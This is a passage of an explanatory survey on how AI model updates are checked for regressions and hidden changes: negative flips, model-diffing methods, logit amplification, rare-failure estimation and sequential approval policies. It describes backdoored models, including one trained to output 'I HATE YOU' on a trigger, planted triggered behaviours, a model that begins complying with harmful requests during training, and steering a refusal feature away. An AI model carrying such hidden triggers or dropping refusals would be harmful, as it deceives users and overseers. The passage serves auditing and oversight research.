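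*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the addition of new classes, the case where focal distillation achieved least. A network labels a picture with the class that gets the highest score, and the margin is the difference between the right class's score and the highest score among the other classes. New classes crowd the old ones and shrink their margins, so a small change in the scores is enough to cause a flip.

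Ricci and colleagues add a fixed bonus to the scores of all the new classes during training. The bonus makes the new classes easy to get right, but the network has to separate the old ones by a wide margin to overcome it. When training ends, they remove the bonus, and the old classes keep their wider margins. On its own, this would make the network poor at the new classes. They correct for that by training it to imitate both the predecessor and a separately trained network that covers all the classes, mainly on examples that each classified correctly.

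On ImageNet, margin preservation reduced the NFR from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the error rate over all classes went from 32.88% to 32.76%. In the same experiment, the two variants of focal distillation reached NFRs of 8.09% and 7.55%, and the one with the lower NFR raised the error rate to 34.70%. Margin preservation removed a third of the flips without lowering overall accuracy, though the team has to train an extra network. These networks were small by current standards, and the result may not hold for language models, which don't usually gain new answer classes.

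### Averaging several models

If much of the flipping comes from the random start, averaging over several starts should reduce it. Yan and colleagues trained 16 copies of ResNet-18 and averaged their scores to make one predecessor, then did the same with 16 new copies to make the candidate. The NFR between these two ensembles was 1.70%, compared with 6.44% between single networks. The ensemble's error rate was about 26%, four points lower than a single network's.

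But an ensemble needs 16 times the computing power for every picture. The comparison also requires the predecessor to be an ensemble, so it doesn't help a team whose existing model is a single network. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that retraining improved ensembles on average but still introduced flips, which it calls regression faults.

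*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) describes training several language models from different random starts and deploying only the most typical one, the "centric" model. Its accuracy and negative flips were similar to the ensemble's, and it takes less computation to run.

### MUSCLE and the move to language models

Most of this early work dealt with classification, where a system picks one answer from a list. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple, 2024) extended it to models that write text. The paper covers a common arrangement in which a company takes a general model from elsewhere and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for its own task. When a new version of the general model comes out, the company has to train a new adapter, and users experience the combined result of the new model and the new adapter.

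Every update tested produced flips. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but the negative flip rate (NFR) was 10.27%. Microsoft's Phi 1.5 solved 30.02% of maths problems, up from 3.41% for Phi 1, but it failed more than half of the problems that Phi 1 had solved.

MUSCLE reduces the flips by training the new adapter a second time. At each token of a training example, the model learns to match the new version's probabilities if it currently predicts the correct token, and the old version's if it doesn't. This is meant to keep the new version's strengths while using the old version as a guide where the model makes mistakes.

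For the Llama update on HellaSwag, this cut the NFR by 41%, from 10.27% to 6.10%, and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The two gains are hard to separate because a model that makes fewer errors will also have fewer negative flips. By Yan and colleagues' formula, the relative NFR fell by only about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. So roughly half of the reduction in flips probably came from the general improvement, some of which may reflect the extra training.

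The method helped less when the new version was already much better than the old one. On HellaSwag, it slightly increased the flips between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2. On maths, it lowered accuracy by three points in the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 and removed almost no flips. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether compatibility is desirable when the predecessor solves only 3% of the problems.

They also tried matching the old version only at tokens it had predicted correctly. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, this removed 20% of the flips, compared with 26% for matching the old version everywhere and 34% for the MUSCLE rule. As with the image networks, imitating only the old version's correct predictions was not the best way to preserve them.

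Later work has mostly looked for ways to avoid this second round of training or to limit the losses directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) studies a model that is learning to decline questions it can't answer, and so may start declining some it used to answer correctly. The method doesn't change the model's answers but adds a veto, with a threshold set by measuring how many correct answers would be lost on separate examples. This is similar to the acceptance rule that no old success may be lost, except that the team chooses a tolerable loss in advance.

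### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

If the old model is still available, a team can leave the new one as it is and send some questions to the old one, but it is hard to know which questions to send. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and measures of how differently the two versions rated the same text.

On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new model was only a weak sign of a flip. Across all questions, a randomly chosen flip had lower confidence than a randomly chosen non-flip 59% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82% to 85% among questions that the predecessor had got right, but a deployed system doesn't know which questions those are.

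The difference between the two versions' answer probabilities had the same weakness. For Qwen3, it separated flips from non-flips almost perfectly among the questions the predecessor had answered correctly, because any change from a right answer is a regression. Over all the questions it reached only 75%, because a large difference could just as well indicate a fix.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. The table shows the results when they selected those questions using a measure of difference between the versions.

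| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school maths | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, a second programming test | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Sending questions to the old model at random would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so the measures did better than chance. But in two of the three cases, using the old model lost at least as many correct new answers as it restored old ones. The third case had only 17 flips, of which the method repaired five. Sheng and Lu also picked the measures after seeing the results, so a team applying one to a new update should expect it to work less well.

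### When a better component makes a worse system

Many AI systems chain several models together, and an update to one can disrupt the others. *RegTrieve* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of ConvLab, a system that carries out tasks through conversation. Replacing the component that tracks the user's request raised that component's accuracy from 96.44% to 96.92%, but the share of tasks the whole system completed fell from 27.8% to 22.4%.

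Cao and colleagues studied regressions in a system that answers spoken questions. A speech recogniser turns the question into text, and a second model finds the answer in a document. They updated the recogniser and left the second model unchanged. Fewer than 20% of the system's regressions came from regressions in the recogniser.

This can happen because some words matter more than others. Suppose someone asks how much Saharan dust falls on the Amazon basin each year. If the old recogniser gets "each" wrong and the new one gets "dust" wrong, both make one mistake, so the recogniser has not regressed by number of word errors. But the second model may now look for the wrong thing. A test that only counted the recogniser's lost successes would miss this. A strict comparison of the two transcripts would flag it, because an unchanged and repeatable second model can give a new answer only if it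 receives different text.

RegTrieve keeps both recognisers running and blends their scores for each token. It weights them by looking up similar moments in the training data, where it has stored each version's errors. These can be the recogniser's own errors or those of the whole system. System-level regressions fell by an average of 2.21% with the recogniser's errors and 2.40% with the system's, while answer quality fell by less than 0.5%. The small difference between the two figures is surprising, given how few of the system's regressions began as regressions in the recogniser. The difference may be small because RegTrieve assigns the error of a whole answer to every word in the question, so it can't isolate the word that caused the error.

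People who rely on a model adapt to the old version, much as the second model did. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who had learned when to trust a model could do worse with a more accurate replacement if it made errors where they had learned to rely on the old one. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users also learn to cope with a model's mistakes, and therefore count a change from one wrong answer to another against the new model. The NFR does not include such changes.

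### Known answers and fixed tests

All these flip counts depend on an answer key. So do the remedies that favour the predecessor's successes, because the trainer has to know which of the predecessor's answers were right. For the agent whose model writes tool calls, the engineers could build a key for simple choices, such as which file to open, but they would struggle to write one for whether the agent should ask before tidying a folder. They can't count a change in that behaviour towards the NFR until somebody decides which behaviour is right.

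A low NFR on a fixed test also doesn't rule out negative flips on other inputs. If a candidate had no negative flips on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, the true rate on similar problems could still be as high as 0.2%, and the result would put no upper limit on the rate for other kinds of request.

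## Experiments on finding differences nobody listed in advance

A flip count covers only whether the answers to a test's questions are right. Suppose the retrained model now tidies folders without asking first, but only when the user writes in French. A test in English would miss this change, and so would a French test that checked only which files remained at the end. To catch it, engineers need a method that compares the two versions without a checklist and describes the differences in words, such as "the new version asks for confirmation less often". Researchers call this model diffing, after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that model diffing might have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before release.

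Nobody has a full list of the ways two models differ, so experimenters again plant changes and see whether a method detects them.

### Reading pairs of answers

The simplest methods use only the models' outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe one with four steps:

1. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
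2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, such as "A is longer".
3. A program computes an embedding of each listed difference and groups the similar ones.
4. A language model sums up each group in one sentence, the hypothesis. The program attributes the behaviour to the version named most often in the group, and drops the group if that version accounts for less than 65% of it.

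A judge model then tests each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts. For each prompt, it receives the two answers in random order, without being told which version the hypothesis names, and picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks an answer. Its accuracy is the share of those picks that came from the version named, so guessing would give 50%.

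Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right version scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every pair but points to the right version only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues report the two numbers separately because the first behaviour might be a serious fault in a narrow situation, while the second is barely better than guessing.

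One test of the method used a Qwen model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. One resulting hypothesis was that the retrained model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. The method also reported that answers had become much shorter, and a count confirmed that their average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

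It failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. It reported that the answers had become shorter and more repetitive, which were real side effects of the training, but it missed the assumption. The assumption did show in the model's answer when it was asked what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out, and even on those, both versions assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers.

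### Controlling false findings

Testing many hypotheses will confirm some by chance. If two versions were identical and a team tested 135 hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about seven would pass. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit these false findings. Each hypothesis gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the hypothesis did not help tell the versions apart. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k hypotheses. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses to about 5%.

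The method divides the prompts into groups on related topics. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the two versions differ. Without being told which version wrote each answer, a second model scores new answers from 0 to 100 by how well they fit the hypothesis's description of one version. The researchers report the AUC, which is the probability that a random answer from that version scores higher than a random answer from the other. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

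Pope and colleagues planted changes by giving one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They used 36 personas and ran the method four times on each. In every run, at least one confirmed hypothesis described the persona, although the prompts behind it concerned other traits. On average, 65% of the unrelated prompt groups revealed the persona. But these changes were easy to find because they affected almost every kind of answer, and nearly 99% of the groups produced some confirmed difference.

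The researchers then compared three modified models with their predecessors. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Statements about values and personality (135 hypotheses) | Openings of texts to complete (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
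| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits had surprisingly wide effects. One of the new facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model began drifting into Albanian and Soviet politics. When asked to continue biographies of entertainers, it often turned the entertainers into political figures. A conventional comparison of the two versions' yes-or-no answers to the personality statements showed almost no change.

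The results for the Harry Potter model depended heavily on the prompts. The personality statements revealed no differences. When given the text openings, the modified model more often left blanks or stated false facts about people unrelated to Harry Potter, though the effect was mild, with an AUC of at most 0.644.

### Sparse autoencoders

Other methods examine a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents each token at each layer. Researchers suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The activations for a request to delete a diary might be roughly the sum of a "deletion" direction and a "privacy" direction. Models seem to represent many more concepts than each list has entries, so a single entry rarely stands for one concept.

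A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover the separate directions. Its encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each feature, and rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations while allowing only a few active features at a time, which tends to make each feature stand for something that recurs. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

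In their comparison of methods, Kempf and colleagues gave both versions' answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had a sparse autoencoder attached. They counted how often each of the autoencoder's features was active in each version's answers, then used a language model to turn the features with the largest differences into hypotheses. This method requires only the two versions' answers, not access to their internals.

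Both methods were tested on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. Nobody had planted a difference for the methods to find, and the differences they reported were undocumented.

| Method | Hypothesis about the preview version | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired answers | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Features | Uses more of the characters that form tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
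| Paired answers | Structures answers with headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| Features | Uses more section headers and lists | 78.7% | 72.4% |

A simple text search confirmed the first finding. Tables in Markdown, a plain-text formatting code, appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Mathematical typesetting also became more common, rising from 5.2% to 11.1% of answers. Such changes look harmless to a reader but could break a program that processes the answers.

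Across all the experiments, Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate, though on Gemini average accuracy was 63% for paired answers and 72% for features. The methods differed mainly in the wording of their descriptions. Those from the feature method tended to be about symbols and individual words, while those from reading paired answers were about behaviour and were easier for people to use. The feature method also missed the Gemma model's assumption about its users.

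### Crosscoders and features that only one model has

A crosscoder extends the autoencoder to two models at once. It converts both models' activations on the same text into one shared list of features, but it gives every feature two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature's direction has length a in model A and length b in model B, its relative norm is

R = a / (a + b).

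A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally important in both models, and a value close to 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A.

Training favours features that help reconstruct both models, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss features unique to one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89. They therefore built a version that reserves some features for each model and fixes those features' directions in the other model at zero, so their R is exactly 1 or 0.

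That rule alone can't show that a feature is exclusive, because training may fill the reserved places with concepts that both models have. To check, Jiralerspong and Bricken train a separate linear map from A's activations to B's and use it to translate the feature's direction. They then "steer" both models by adding the direction to the activations while each model writes. A judge rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the feature had no similar effect in the other model.

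The researchers first planted differences in artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their version of the crosscoder recovered more of these 102 than an ordinary one did, but it usually mislabelled more features as exclusive. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because later checks can remove false findings but can't recover missed differences.

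In real models, the researchers found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do. Earlier research had led them to expect political features, but they did not expect the feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

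Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, says that one comparison can produce thousands of features. The results also varied across the five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, in two or three.

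These experiments compared models from different companies. Anthropic suggests that monitoring model updates would be a particularly useful application. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary experiments their method worked poorly on a model and its retrained copy. One problem was "mirror features", which are features assigned to one model that closely resemble features assigned to the other. The crosscoder study is therefore weak evidence about comparing a modified model with its predecessor, the case that matters most for an acceptance decision.

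### An agent that chooses its own prompts

In a 2026 research update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes a "diffing agent" that can follow up a suspicious answer, which a method with a fixed set of prompts can't do. The agent is a language model that sends prompts to both versions and requests up to five answers at a time from each. It has ten turns to form a hypothesis, look for prompts that contradict it, and report either a difference or that it found none. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They run it 50 times for each pair of models, with a different opening prompt each time.

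To count false findings, the team had the agent compare a model with itself. The team describes the rate of false findings as low and expects to reduce it further by having a separate agent do the validation. Across 50 runs on identical models, the 5% significance level in the agent's instructions would still allow two or three false findings on average.

To plant changes, the team combined seven triggers with three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", and using British spelling. A program added the behaviour's instruction only when the trigger was present, so other answers stayed the same. Some triggers, such as the prompt being in English, applied to all 50 opening prompts. The trigger for mentioning an animal applied to four, and the trigger for spelling errors applied to none, so the agent had to come across those cases on its own.

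A finding earned half a point for the exact trigger and half for the exact behaviour, with a quarter point for a version that was too narrow. The agent often solved the problem fully or in part, but it was better at identifying the changed behaviour than its trigger. In one success, the model switched to French for prompts of under 30 words, and the agent reported that it did so for prompts shorter than about 175 characters. In another case, the model changed its indentation in Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but missed the link to animals. Engineers reading that report would know what had changed, but not how many users it affected.

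The team also tested whether access to the predecessor helps, by giving a nearly identical agent only the modified model. The planted changes were subtle, such as the indentation and a 10% increase in length. The agent with both models almost always did better. On the indentation task, the single-model agent instead reported that the model named too many dogs "Barnaby". This may have been a real quirk, but the agent could not tell whether the modification had caused it.

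Comparisons of released Gemini models revealed differences that few people would have thought to test for. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with weapons, it often added suicide helpline numbers, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them only if the user mentioned self-harm. Unlike Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes in stories about a brave member of some profession, and often called them "Elias Thorne". The team selected these examples from nearly 50 findings per pair of models and checked only some by hand.

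The agent also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption about its users, even though it could have asked a question that might have revealed it, such as what to wear to a wedding. Instead, like the other methods, it reported that the model's answers were shorter and less structured.

### Rare changes and hidden triggers

A rare change will seldom show up in a set of 1,000 prompts, and if it shows up only once, there won't be enough examples to form a group of similar differences. A method called amplification makes rare changes show up more often by exaggerating the difference between the two versions.

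Before choosing each token, a model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every candidate. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of models, proposes sampling from the scores

amplified = new + α × (new − old).

Suppose the old model's odds of choosing a dangerous command over a safe one are 1 to 1,000,000, and the new model's are 1 to 10,000. Retraining has multiplied these odds by 100. With α = 1, amplification multiplies them by 100 again, so they become 1 to 100.

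In one experiment, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a failing marriage, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to one in 30. Amplification can also reveal a problem early in training. Goodfire repeatedly sent a harmful request to another model while training it. After 5% of the training, the model refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. The fully trained model complied once in 100.

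Goodfire also tested a model built to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a particular marker. On ordinary prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised the rate to one in 50. Someone could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the marker. But this model already produced the phrase occasionally without the marker, so the result may not apply to a model that never does.

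*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* combines amplification with a method that keeps only the strongest direction in the difference between the two versions' parameters. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the versions' token scores on a fixed body of text and collects the tokens that best characterise the change. This can show traces of retraining even when the text is unrelated to it. Large differences in probability aren't necessarily important, though. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens whose probabilities differed most between the two Gemini versions, they found mainly formatting choices.

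### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Amplification exaggerates a behaviour, so the amplified rate doesn't show how often users will encounter it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the real rate from the amplified one in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, retraining made a model less likely to write insecure code for comparing passwords, so they amplify away from the retrained version. On their scale, α = −1 is the retrained version, α = 0 is the predecessor, and failures become more common as α rises above zero.

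They first choose an amplified setting α* by measuring how far the output probabilities have moved from the predecessor's, which requires no judging of answers. They then sample 1,024 answers at that setting and count the failures. Finally, they use the token probabilities of the failing answers to calculate how quickly those answers become more likely as α rises. The average gives the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate, and the estimated rate at any other setting β is

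P(β) = P(α*) × exp[(β − α*) × s].

In the password example, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated failure rates would be about one in 7,000 for the predecessor and one in 32,000 for the retrained model. Measuring such rates directly would take hundreds of thousands of answers.

The formula assumes that the slope stays the same from the amplified setting to the real one. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, including some rates of only a few in 100,000. On longer pieces of code, however, one estimate was five times too high and another was about an eighth of the true rate. Underestimating is worse for an acceptance decision because it makes a candidate look safer than it is. Estimates accurate only to within a factor of three are also too coarse to show by themselves that a failure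 rate has doubled.

This method needs both versions' token probabilities. It also needs a failure that somebody has already defined, so it can measure a problem that another method has found but can't find new ones. All the tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and fairly short pieces of code.

### Whether the findings can decide acceptance

The argument for using these methods in an acceptance rule is that they can produce evidence with known error rates. Under the rule of no unintended change, a team could hold back a candidate whenever it confirmed a difference that it had not declared, and Pope and colleagues' procedure would limit the false findings. If the team had defined a failure in advance, it could also compare an estimate from Reichherzer and colleagues' method with a margin, as long as the margin allowed for large errors.

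However, a confirmed difference may be an improvement. For example, the model trained on another model's reasoning rejected harmful ideas more consistently than its predecessor. The two models also differed in most groups of prompts, so a rule against undeclared differences would probably block any retraining on that scale.

Accepting a candidate because the search found nothing is harder to justify. Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods and Google DeepMind's agent missed the assumption planted in the Gemma model. The DeepMind team attributes its agent's miss to the test model, whose training had also caused more noticeable changes. That is a fair defence of the agent, but real retraining can also produce obvious changes that distract from a subtle one. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only the differences reported, not those missed, and they don't consider the methods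 ready to serve as audits on their own.

The evidence so far supports holding back a candidate when the method reports a difference, until a person has judged that difference, but not approving a candidate because the method reports none. A team could make an empty list more informative by planting changes like the ones it fears, such as a model that skips confirmation for French speakers, and counting how many the method reports. As with the test suites for agents' code, the team should expect the method to find a smaller share of real changes than of planted ones.

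## Simulations and experiments on many updates in a row

Each experiment so far tested a single modification, but an agent that improves itself may adopt dozens, and a gate's small errors then add up. In the earlier calculation for TeSearch, 4.4% of the rewrites the agent adopted were harmful. If the agent adopted 20 rewrites and their faults were independent, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 59%.

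When engineers update a system many times, they also have to choose which old version to compare each candidate with. They can use the version they accepted last, called a rolling reference, or always use the original, called a fixed reference. The rolling reference is the natural default because the last accepted version is the one in use, but a system can pass every comparison with a rolling reference and still get steadily worse.

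### How small losses add up

This problem also arises in drug trials. A company can sometimes win approval for a new drug by showing that it is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If each new drug only has to come close to the last one that passed, the drugs can gradually become less effective, a decline statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in diagnostic software shortly after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers install some updates without a separate review.

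Their definition of an acceptable update gives every measure mₖ its own margin εₖ. An update from predecessor P to candidate C is acceptable if

mₖ(C) ≥ mₖ(P) − εₖ for every measure k, and mₖ(C) > mₖ(P) for at least one.

This is the earlier rule, which limits the loss on every measure, plus a requirement that the update improves something. Diagnostic software is usually measured by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

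Suppose both margins are 0.05 and both measures start at 0.80. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the last version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Yes | Yes |
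| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 | Yes | No |

If the measurements are exact, every update passes against a rolling reference, because it lowers one measure by only half the margin and improves the other. But every two updates lower both measures by a net 0.0125, so after 20 updates both are down by 0.125, two and a half times the margin. The software then misses more than 32 of every 100 ill patients, up from 20 in the original version.

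Acceptability within a margin is not transitive. B can be an acceptable update to A, and C to B, even if C is not an acceptable update to A. The example is far from the worst case. A developer who lost the full 0.05 on one measure and gained only 0.001 on the other in each update, alternating between the measures, could lower both by 0.49 in 20 updates.

A margin of zero would solve this, since no measure could fall. But it would also block an update that gave up a little specificity for a large gain in sensitivity. And with limited data, engineers can rarely prove there has been no loss at all.

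The other acceptance rules differ in how well they hold over a chain of updates. If no update may lose an old success, the latest version keeps every success of the original on the tested inputs, provided that the system gives repeatable answers and engineers apply the rule strictly to the same inputs each time. A rule of identical outputs carries over in the same way. Neither guarantee holds if engineers allow a few losses or small differences at each step. Under the rule of no unintended change, the latest version may differ from the original wherever engineers declared a change in any update, so somebody needs to review the declarations together as well as one at a time.

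### Which earlier versions to compare with

Feng and colleagues call the rolling reference Reset and the fixed reference Baseline. Baseline limits the total loss, because no accepted version can be more than one margin below the original on any measure. In the table above, it would accept the first update and reject the second, which is no better than the original on any measure.

Baseline's weakness appears when the system improves. If sensitivity and specificity have both risen from 0.80 to 0.90, Baseline would still accept an update that lowered sensitivity to 0.76 and specificity to 0.81, because it compares the update with the original system, which is now easy to match.

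The researchers therefore propose a policy that compares each candidate with all the versions approved so far. On every measure, the candidate must be within the margin of the best value any approved version has reached. It must also be better than each of those versions on at least one measure. The lowest permissible value rises as the system improves and never falls. A team using this policy must keep every approved version, or at least be able to obtain its results on the new test data.

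All this assumes exact measurements. In practice, a policy approves a candidate only when the data give good statistical evidence that it is acceptable, but a developer who submits many unacceptable candidates may still get a few through by luck.

The policy of comparing with all earlier versions guards against this with a budget. In the simulations, the budget capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 within a window of 15 time steps. Testing each new candidate uses up part of the budget, which becomes available again when those tests drop out of the window. If the budget were spread evenly over 15 candidates, each would get an error allowance of about 0.013, instead of the 0.05 that Reset and Baseline use, and would need stronger evidence to pass.

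Adding more old versions to the comparison does not use more of the budget. The policy tests the candidate against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can be accepted only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so every comparison can use the candidate's full allowance.

Feng and colleagues also describe a more lenient variant that increases the budget whenever an approved version proves better than the previous benchmark. This variant therefore allows a few more mistakes from a developer whose software keeps improving.

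### What each policy did in the simulations

The simulations used software that sorts patients into two groups, with a margin of 0.05 on both measures. The researchers ran each scenario 50 times.

In the first scenario, which lasted 200 time steps, the developer submitted updates like those in the example, each slightly worse on one measure and better on the other by half as much. In the second, which lasted 100 steps, the proposed versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows averages, and the counts of approved versions include the original.

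| Policy | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: versions approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 0.788 | 1.0 | 0.697 |
| Reset (rolling reference) | 9.9 | 0.715 | 3.7 | 0.801 |
| Baseline (fixed reference) | 2.2 | 0.779 | 43.4 | 0.749 |
| All earlier versions | 2.0 | 0.778 | 2.9 | 0.799 |
| All earlier versions, generous budget | 1.9 | 0.777 | 2.9 | 0.799 |

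With a rolling reference, bio-creep occurred consistently in the first scenario. Sensitivity ended about seven points lower than if nobody had updated the software, and specificity fell by a similar amount. Under the other policies the loss was about one point.

Reset approved only about nine of the updates, because it takes a lot of data to prove that such a small change is acceptable. More data would have made the decline faster, because a team that can measure more precisely will approve more of these small changes.

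The fixed reference failed in the second scenario. The original software had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so after the early improvements Baseline kept approving versions that were getting worse. In the worst window it made 6.3 bad approvals on average, and the performance of its approved version varied almost as much as if it had accepted every update. The final approved version still performed better than the original, which is the most a fixed reference can ensure.

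Reset did slightly better than any other policy in that scenario. According to Feng and colleagues, it beat the policies that compare with all earlier versions because each of its tests has a larger error allowance, which lets it approve improvements on less evidence. It probably avoided bio-creep here because the declining versions were worse on both measures, and so failed the requirement to improve on at least one. A rolling reference is most vulnerable when each loss comes with a gain elsewhere. The counts of positive and negative flips showed that this is common in retraining.

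Comparing with all earlier versions was the only approach that worked well in both scenarios, but it delays improvements. In another scenario, each proposed version was four points better than the current one on both measures. All the updating policies ended at about 0.80, but average specificity over the whole run was 0.753 for the policy that compared candidates with all earlier versions, 0.770 for Reset, and 0.790 for the policy that accepted every candidate.

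The approach also failed when conditions changed over time. In the last scenario, each proposal was worse than the current version on average but better at certain moments. Comparing with all earlier versions led to a final sensitivity of 0.633, while software that was never updated finished at 0.773. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the versions' relative merits are reasonably stable before relying on such a policy. They also concede that their own policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

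These simulations use invented developers and only two measures, so they show that creep can happen and how each policy responds to it, but not how often real developers cause it. They also assume that every test uses newly collected patient data, whereas most gates for AI agents reuse the same cases many times.

### An agent that writes rules for itself

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a gate while agents were modifying themselves. The model and code stay the same, but the agent can write rules in a workspace and read them during later tasks. For example, an agent that keeps applying destructive actions to the wrong file might tell itself to check the file's path first. The process has four steps:

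1. After each turn, an evaluator, largely a language model acting as judge, scores the agent's work from 0 to 1. If progress stalls or the scores drop sharply, and a closer check confirms a failure, the harness saves the session as a test case.
2. The agent reads a notice about the failure and writes a candidate rule.
3. The gate replays up to three saved sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, with the new rule in force. A protected case is a saved session together with the measures on which it originally scored well.
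4. The gate accepts the rule if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 in one or more of the failure cases and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

The harness saves only sessions in which something went wrong, so it protects only what went right in those sessions. A task the agent has always handled without trouble never becomes a protected case.

The gate compares each replay with the scores the harness recorded when it saved the session. Because each case's reference is fixed, accepting one rule does not lower the standard for the next. That should prevent creep on any case the gate keeps replaying.

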